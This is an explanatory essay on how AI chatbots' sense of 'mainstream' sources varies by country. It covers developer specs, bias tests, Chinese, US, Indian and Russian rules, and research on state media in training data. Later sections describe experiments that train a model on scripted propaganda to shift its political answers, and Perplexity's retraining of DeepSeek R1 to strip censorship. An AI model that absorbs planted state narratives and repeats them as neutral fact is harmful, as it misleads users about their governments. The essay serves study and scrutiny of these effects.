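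On China, OpenAI openly rejects the mainstream view of the country where the event happened. Its preferred answer about Tiananmen Square describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and explains that China censors discussion of them. The company reasons that refusing to discuss a divisive event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The evidence for the massacre is strong enough to justify the answer, but a model can't learn much from this example about harder cases, because OpenAI gives no test for when a country's press is too restricted to follow. Serbia is much harder because it has both critical and captured channels.

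OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, which limits how far a local version of ChatGPT may differ. The rule on objectivity has "user" authority, so users and outside developers can explicitly override it. The rule that no topic is off limits is a "guideline", a weaker default that context alone can override. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promises that localisation won't override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". So a Serbian edition should be as objective as an American one, by whatever standard of objectivity the model has learned, unless a law requires otherwise. Localisation could in principle loosen the guideline that no topic is off limits, although elsewhere in the same document OpenAI counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users.

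### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced that the document had been reorganised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

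Two of the additions bear on country. One covers how the model should use context, including past conversations and stored memories, to understand what a person wants. The other sets a default of following relevant social norms. If a user in Belgrade has made clear in earlier chats that they support Vučić, the rule on objectivity means the model shouldn't blame foreign agents for the protests just to please them. How the model should use the fact that the user lives in Serbia is less clear. Using Serbian sources might be sensible attention to context, or it might be a way of guessing which perspective the user would prefer. Social norms raise the same difficulty, because norms about how to speak of a president, a religion or a war differ between countries and between groups within a country.

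Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. The older Tiananmen example has the same weakness.

OpenAI has a principled reason for leaving many questions open. It argued in March 2026 that if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair argument about obeying instructions, but a weaker reason for not specifying which country's outlets count as "reliable sources", because a model has to rely on some outlets before it can answer at all. If OpenAI doesn't specify them, the training data and human raters determine which outlets the model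 trusts, and nobody has to defend the choice.

### Claude and the official bodies

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The January 2026 version compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep political divisions. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself. This reticence applies where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state it plainly, even if some people won't like it.

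The constitution is the most explicit of the three about authority. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence in a claim to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of official scientific or government bodies. This resembles xAI's warning about mainstream authority, but Anthropic says what should replace deference. A model following this rule would have had no reason to doubt the Holocaust figure, because the evidence behind it is overwhelming.

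Official bodies also disagree with each other, so a rule based on evidence is easier to apply abroad than one based on institutions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control recommended masks for children from the age of two, while the World Health Organization advised against requiring them for children aged five and under. A model told to follow the health authorities would have had two conflicting answers for a parent in Toronto or Belgrade, but Claude would at least have a reason to look at the studies because its rule is based on evidence.

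For most news, however, Claude has no study to examine. It has only someone's report of what happened in a square in Belgrade, and must decide how much to trust it. Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It also accepts that people can properly rely on sources they can't check, such as an encyclopaedia or a good doctor, as long as their trust would change if the source became unreliable. This is a sensible standard, and the on-air apologies from Hungarian and Serbian public channels are the kind of evidence that should affect Claude's trust. Like OpenAI, though, Anthropic leaves the model to work out which outlets meet the standard in each country.

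Anthropic also asks Claude to respect many traditions and worldviews and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. But the system prompts it published for Claude in 2025 included a standing note that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 US presidential election, and no similar note for any other country's election. The note had a practical purpose, because the election fell near the end of the models' training data and many users asked about it. It is harmless, but it shows that Anthropic expected people to ask about US politics.

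### How the companies test for neutrality

Both OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after the US government began to demand neutrality from the models its agencies buy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the American parties and from culturally prominent issues. It worded each topic in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative version. Another model then graded the replies from 0 to 1 on five faults:

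- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political heat
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue where several are legitimate
- declining to answer without good reason

OpenAI found that its models were close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts producing the most bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The company estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure depends heavily on what people ask, and most conversations are about topics like recipes, code and homework.

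Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democratic approach to healthcare and a case for the Republican one. A grader model checks whether Claude put equal effort into both answers, and separately whether it acknowledged counterarguments and whether it refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic released the test for others to use, and cautioned that small differences may not mean much because the companies' models ran under different conditions.

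Pairing lets evaluators judge whether two answers are equally good without deciding what the right answer on healthcare is. Someone still has to choose which two sides make a pair, and Anthropic chose the sides of American politics. The test therefore measures whether a model is balanced within what Hallin would call the American sphere of legitimate controversy. It can't detect a model that treats an ongoing Serbian dispute as settled, because none of the pairs cover one.

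Anthropic said it had focused on American politics and single replies, and hadn't measured performance in other countries' political contexts. OpenAI said it had started with US English, and that early results suggested the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. This is plausible, since a model can dismiss a user's view or cover only one side in any language, but it doesn't follow that a model is equally neutral everywhere. A grader that detects loaded wording about American immigration may well miss it in a question about the Hungarian minority in Romania.

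In March 2026, the company's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a more general set of tests, which measure how well models follow the whole Model Spec. These tests can be no more specific about country than the Model Spec is.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that objectivity is too incoherent a concept to be useful and that AI should aim for "maximum equal approval" instead. An answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side approves. An answer that 80% of each side finds fair is better than one that 60% of each side finds fair. An answer with 95% approval from one side and 70% from the other is not neutral, even though more people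 approve of it overall.

This would force a developer to say which country it has in mind, because it can't poll the two sides without first naming them. A Serbian version would need to poll the students' supporters and Vučić's. It also has a drawback that paired prompts avoid. If one camp believes something false, as can happen when a government has a loyal press, the answer that satisfies both camps equally may have to be vague about the evidence.

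### A test with searching switched on

OpenAI left web search out of its 2025 evaluation, saying that choosing sources involves separate systems. The evaluation therefore omits the stage at which an instruction to trust or doubt the media matters most. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, studied that stage directly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and required a single name for each. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

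Neither model adapted its recommendations much to the district. GPT recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. A recommendation doesn't have to match the local majority, but if "mainstream" meant what most people around the user consider normal, the recommendations mostly didn't reflect it.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface with a prompt that required a choice, while ChatGPT refuses to tell people how to vote. The objection is reasonable for ordinary use. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports Parikh's reply that simple tricks drew largely the same recommendations from the consumer apps, and that the more important finding was how the models decide what to search for before they choose.

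Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 out of 30 cases when it had no web access. Its searches often returned conservative sources alongside nonpartisan ones, so these sources probably influenced its choices a great deal. The researchers also found instructions in some of Grok's requests that they hadn't written and couldn't normally see, which makes it harder to separate the influence of the sources from that of the prompt.

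Grok 4 had scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test a year earlier. The versions and the tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model may write equally good essays for both parties on request and still rely on one side's voter guides when it finds its own sources.

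## What do governments require models to treat as the accepted account?

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own instructions on sources, and xAI rewrote its instructions within days. Developers have less freedom where a government has its own view of what counts as the accepted account. A government can require a model to take a position, forbid it to take one, or buy only models that it judges neutral. The effects are quite different. A model that may not criticise a war can still decline to discuss it, whereas a model that must call the war just has no way out. A condition on government purchases leaves everyone else free to use a partisan model, as long as its developer can do without the government's money.

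### China's exam for models

China has the most detailed rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, Sidley's English translation) require anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "adhere to the core socialist values". These are twelve values promoted by the Communist Party, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law, all as the Party understands them. The same article forbids inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that serves only users elsewhere.

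The first draft of China's measures required output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final text, which took effect in August 2023, requires only effective steps to improve accuracy, but it keeps the clause on socialist values.

"Core socialist values" is too vague for engineers to test against, so developers use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but regulators can use it when they decide whether to register a chatbot for public release. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

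The standard lists 31 risks, eight of which are violations of socialist values. The list includes promoting terrorism, as it would in most countries. It also includes "harming the national image" and undermining national unity, but whether a statement does either of these depends much more on what the government thinks of it.

Developers have to look for these risks before they collect any training text. They take a random sample from each source, which can be a whole web domain, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they must not use the source. Applied as written, this rule would exclude a dissident Chinese news site for its normal output. A Norwegian newspaper that writes mostly about Norway would probably pass, but the developer would then have to filter out any articles on Xinjiang that broke the rules. The resulting model would therefore learn about China from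 text that China's government finds acceptable.

The standard allows text from abroad if developers "reasonably" combine it with domestic text, but sets no ratio. "Abroad" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

Developers also write banks of test questions, which they must update at least once a month, and check the model against pass marks.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
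|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to a bank of 2,000 or more questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| A bank of 500 or more questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| A bank of 500 or more questions that the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

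The last row matters most here because it prevents a developer from passing by making the model silent about Chinese politics. The questions that a model should not refuse must include ones about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". Suppose someone asks how many Chinese soldiers died in the 2020 border clash with India. The official figure is four, and in 2021 a Chinese court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months for casting doubt on it. A model fails if it refuses such questions too often, and it risks defaming the martyrs if it gives a higher number. The ban on alternatives and the limit on refusals together make four the safe answer, without the standard having to specify it.

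A Chinese national standard also requires developers to use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". It doesn't name a country, but the context implies China. It is less clear how developers would find out what people in mainland China think about sensitive subjects, since the government censors the media in which they might express their views.

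Chinese companies may not follow all of this closely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and got more facts wrong. Wired's report on the study gives refusal rates of 36% for DeepSeek and 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot, against less than 3% for OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. It also reports that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

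Censorship is the most likely explanation for the Chinese models' worse results. The models might also be weaker or built for different customers, but the gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which a generally weak model should struggle with too. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the behaviour. A company might be more cautious than the law demands, and some of a model's refusals might come from training on web text that censors had already filtered. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's origin made a bigger difference than the language.

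Users can at least see when a model refuses to answer. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a medical paper on the model's risks, gives an example that is harder to notice. Asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, where parents had protested, DeepSeek supported suppressing the protests and defended limits on press coverage as a way to stop false information from causing "unnecessary social panic". A user who knew nothing about Shaanxi could take this for ordinary public health advice. One case can't show how often the model answers like this, however.

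In the autumn of 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The center later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic.

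The direction of these results agrees with Pan and Xu's, which is a good reason to believe it. The factor of four is harder to interpret, because a rival government supplied both the list of misleading narratives and the account of what really happened. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the center to test Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points", but had not asked for a matching test of whether models repeat misleading claims from the US government. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from the government's own guidance on AI risk.

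This matters little for a question about whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, because the evidence is the same whichever government is asking, but it matters more for Taiwan's status. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, Washington "acknowledges" that position without endorsing it, and most people in Taiwan hold a view different from both, so a model that doesn't give Beijing's answer still has to give another party's.

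### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to try to remove all the Chinese restrictions. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could retrain it. Perplexity called its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and promised "unbiased, accurate, and factual" answers.

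Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. It then built a classifier to recognise questions about them and ran it over questions from customers who had agreed to let the company train on them. This produced about 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity collected answers to these prompts, along with the reasoning behind each answer, and trained the model on them. The company said that finding factual answers with sound reasoning was the hardest part.

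Perplexity tested both models on more than 1,000 questions. Human raters and other models judged how often each one dodged a question or gave a sanitised answer. R1 often did so. R1 1776, the retrained model, hardly ever did, and it performed about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. Most of the restrictions were therefore in R1's weights, where more training could change them, and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

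These refusals may return after being removed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for topics that a smaller version of R1 1776 would refuse to discuss. The removal mostly held at full precision, but some refusals in line with the Communist Party came back in a compressed copy, of the kind people run to save memory.

Perplexity measured whether the model evaded questions, not whether its answers were accurate. A model could get a perfect score by answering every question about China with a confident American account, right or wrong. The people who chose the topics and the answers worked for an American company, and Perplexity did not publish the training answers, so outsiders can't check which sources it treated as factual. All 300 topics were subjects censored in China, so nobody was looking for subjects on which an American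 answer might need correcting.

The company's own example shows the retraining at its best. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company, R1 gave Beijing's position on Taiwan without addressing the share price. R1 1776 discussed chip supply and the risk of war. Its answer is better by almost any country's standard, and presumably for an investor in Beijing too, because it addresses the question.

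### The American government as a customer

On the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, President Trump also signed an order on which models the government may buy. It would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", he said, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

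- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- Ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

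Trump's order is mild compared with China's rules. Private customers can still buy what they like, and Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can keep an ideological judgment in a model they sell to the government if they disclose it, for instance by showing the system prompt.

The order's idea of neutrality is still odd, because in its opening section Trump defines DEI to include concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some of these are political positions, but psychologists also study unconscious bias and disagree about how far it affects behaviour. A model that summarised their findings fairly would be truth-seeking, but an official could object that it was incorporating a listed concept. In Hallin's terms, Trump has moved some current American disputes into the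 sphere of deviance and asked models to be neutral about the rest.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The office told agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests. The office's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. National security systems are exempt, though the office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

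Agencies can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. The second question is sensible for a model that had to pass China's tests, but a vendor doesn't have to list the changes it made to satisfy the US government in the same way, so the US government's own demands are treated as the default.

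In the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the contractor promises that the model won't "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A developer could break this promise by accident, so it is stricter than Trump's order, which forbids only intentional bias. Officials can supply the questions used to test the model. If they find a breach and the contractor doesn't fix it in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend use of the model or end the contract.

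The promise is also impossible to keep if read literally, because "Vaccines cause autism" is a viewpoint and a truthful model has to disfavour it. The department also requires truth-seeking from the contractor, but the clause has no rule for a conflict between the two requirements, so in practice an official would decide whether a given answer was accurate or biased.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, spent 2026 drafting its own clause. A coalition of contractors objected that companies supplying someone else's model can't generally "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency mostly gave way, and by October it had cut the list of principles and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first (Will,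 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, responded to the change with "Hallelujah".

The agency kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what this meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still pressure a vendor, but less easily than under the earlier drafts. This seems about right, because a company can more easily show that it made "reasonable efforts" than that it never disfavoured a viewpoint.

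The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day, the Pentagon instead gave its buyers contract language that they can adapt to each purchase, in a memo reminding them that compliance with both principles is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to several departments may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

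None of these documents specifies which news outlets a model should believe. The government's preference for domestic suppliers may have more influence on that. In its letter, the Energy Department tells buyers to prioritise American-developed AI, and an early draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a formal definition of "American AI Systems". If a federal employee asks one of these models about Serbia, the answer will reflect whatever view of the Serbian press an American developer's training produced.

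### India's complaint about Gemini

Governments can also pressure a developer without a rule written for the purpose. In February 2024 a user in India asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of policies some experts called fascist, and mentioned the treatment of dissent and religious minorities. When the user asked the same question about Donald Trump, Gemini avoided it and suggested a Google search.

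Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for information technology, said the reply directly violated Indian rules on online platforms and the criminal code. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar answered that being unreliable didn't exempt a platform from the law.

Google could defend the reply on Modi because it attributed the criticism to critics. The contrast with Trump is harder to defend, because an American company's product discussed a strong accusation against India's leader but treated the same accusation against an American politician as too sensitive to discuss. The user never learned which experts the reply referred to, or whether they were Indian.

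On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to the Indian public. Developers and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still made platforms warn users that an AI model's output might be wrong.

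Meanwhile, Google had stopped Gemini from answering questions about the Indian election, as part of a wider restriction in countries voting that year. Nobody had ordered Google to praise Modi, but the complaint made critical answers about him risky. The easiest way to avoid that risk was to give no answer, so Indian voters lost access to favourable replies as well as critical ones.

### Russia's official truth

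Russia's most important rule on what a model may accept as fact is a March 2022 law that punishes "knowingly false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. Russian courts have regularly treated the Defence Ministry's account as the true one, so publishing evidence that Russian troops killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha can count as spreading falsehoods. The law applies to people, not models, but a Moscow company still has to consider it when deciding what its chatbot should say about Bucha.

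At a conference on AI in Moscow in November 2023, President Vladimir Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models were selective and biased, and ignored or even "cancelled" Russian culture. He has a point, since a model trained mainly on English text may know Russian culture poorly. But a developer could fix this gap by adding more Russian books, and the gap doesn't support the Defence Ministry's version of the war.

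In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry published a draft AI law that goes further. As published, it would have developers take account of "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which Putin defined by decree in 2022 to include patriotism, service to the fatherland and historical memory. As with China's socialist values, engineers would need a list of test questions before they could apply these. The draft would also let the government restrict foreign models that break Russian rules, which could leave Russians who want a different account of the war with fewer models to ask.

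## How does one country's press shape a model built in another?

A government can give orders only to developers who do business in its country, but its media can affect models built anywhere. Developers train on text from the open web, where state outlets publish a lot for free. The most thorough test of this so far is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They report six studies that trace the text of Chinese newspapers into training data and then look for its effects in the answers of American chatbots. They say no single study is decisive, because each result has other possible explanations, and that their case rests on how the six fit together.

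### Chinese state text in the training data

China is a good place to start because the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers to print, and researchers can trace the copies. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 newspaper articles that some of the team had already traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought. They call the combined set "state-coordinated media".

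They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

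About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. For pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

The researchers also report that matching pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference, because it compares text copied all over the web with pages on a single website. When they searched CulturaX the same way for text copied from Wikipedia, 0.13% of pages matched, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1.

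Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's, and one for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting all of it, so the researchers think the main cause is official language spreading across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked Xinhua and the People's Daily would therefore still collect most of this text.

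OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models could reproduce. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of each. The models produced a near copy of the second half for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. One of the phrases was a string of Party slogans about the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds".

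A model's ability to recite a text doesn't quite prove that it trained on that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted texts from a training set, retrained the model from scratch, and found that it could still complete many of them word for word (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On*). This weakens the claim that GPT-4o trained on a particular article. It matters less for the claim about influence, since a model that picked up the slogans from near copies on company websites has still learned them.

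### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, researchers have to add it and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT, so Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
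- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics and dates
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones

Each version then received the same training in English on how to answer questions. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received no extra Chinese text. A version retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had made no difference.

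All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, but scripted articles had the strongest effect. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects, so subject matter can't explain the whole difference, and the scripts themselves seem to have added to the effect.

The 80% is how often one answer was friendlier than the other, and a single softened adjective could be enough to count. Some changes were much larger. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

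The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese and less in Korean. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and these languages share some tokens with simplified Chinese.

One of Nature's peer reviewers objected that the experiment was unlike commercial training, in which a much larger model learns from state text mixed with neutral and critical text. The researchers largely agreed. They also point out that later training data tends to influence models more, and Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles after all its other pretraining data. They got similar results with Llama 3.1, but that doesn't remove the problem. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much such news has changed ChatGPT's.

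### The same question in Chinese and English

A model draws more on Chinese text when answering in Chinese than when answering in English. If state media has influenced commercial models, their Chinese answers should therefore be more favorable to China's government than their English ones.

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, using 70 questions about China. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

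The researchers extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using other models as judges. On China, the answer in Chinese was judged friendlier in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88% for the larger Claude Opus, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The gap was larger for each company's more capable model. Answers in Chinese also tended to be friendlier to Russia and North Korea, though not with every model, while those about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

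Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with real ones. It used 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared in return for free access, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave friendlier answers in Chinese.

The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In about half of those they examined, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, so some of its phrasing probably reaches people who never asked it anything.

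The same peer reviewer found all this unsurprising, because a model can be expected to reflect the text it learned from. Waight and colleagues replied that the result wasn't guaranteed. A model uses many of the same weights for every language, and companies put a lot of effort into post-training. Either could have evened out the answers, but neither did on these tests.

### From China to 37 other countries

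In the last study, the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, including Hungary, Serbia, Norway, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The lower a country's press freedom score, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, each language gave the more favourable answer about equally often, or the national language was slightly more critical. The researchers suggest that outlets competing for an audience may publish more negative news.

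A correlation across 37 countries could have other causes. For example, the models may write Turkmen badly, and a judge might read a vague answer as a favorable one. If so, their Turkmen answers should also seem more favorable to other countries. The researchers asked about the United States and China in all these languages and didn't find the same trend, so poor Turkmen is unlikely to be the main explanation.

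Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence on models to be strongest under three conditions:

- It publishes a large volume of text on a subject.
- It words its main ideas the same way each time, which makes them easy for a model to pick up.
- It publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and that people speak mainly in one country.

A government that controls its press can easily meet the first two conditions. Whether it can meet the third depends on the language. Spanish text comes from some twenty countries, so it is hard for any one government to dominate. Hungarian text comes mostly from Hungary, so a Hungarian speaker in Romania who asks a model about Serbia in Hungarian will get an answer based largely on what people in Hungary have published.

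None of these conditions requires the text to be propaganda. In a smaller study of childhood vaccine schedules in at least 59 countries, researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way.

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and the companies had more or less retired the models it tested by the time it appeared, as the researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They therefore repeated the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. *Cross-National Audit*, on the companion website, again finds more favourable answers where the press is less free. For most of the newer models, the team replaced the single judge with a panel of six. This is an improvement, because in the paper GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's.

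In the newer tests, according to *Model Audit*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions in at least one language. The team left those questions out because a refusal usually loses to a real answer. All nine models were still friendlier to China in Chinese, though DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of the time. Its gap was small because it already praised China's political system in English, and a comparison between languages can't detect a bias that a model has in both.

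Newer models also complete more state-media phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Some of the increase may come from a change in the test, since only the newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it.

In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026), Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press concluded that investment in state media is "paying dividends in the age of AI". The researchers have no evidence that any government intended its state media to influence AI models in the past, but they expect governments to try now. Someone who reads a People's Daily claim in a chatbot's answer doesn't have the newspaper's name to warn them of its source.

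### Is English a neutral baseline?

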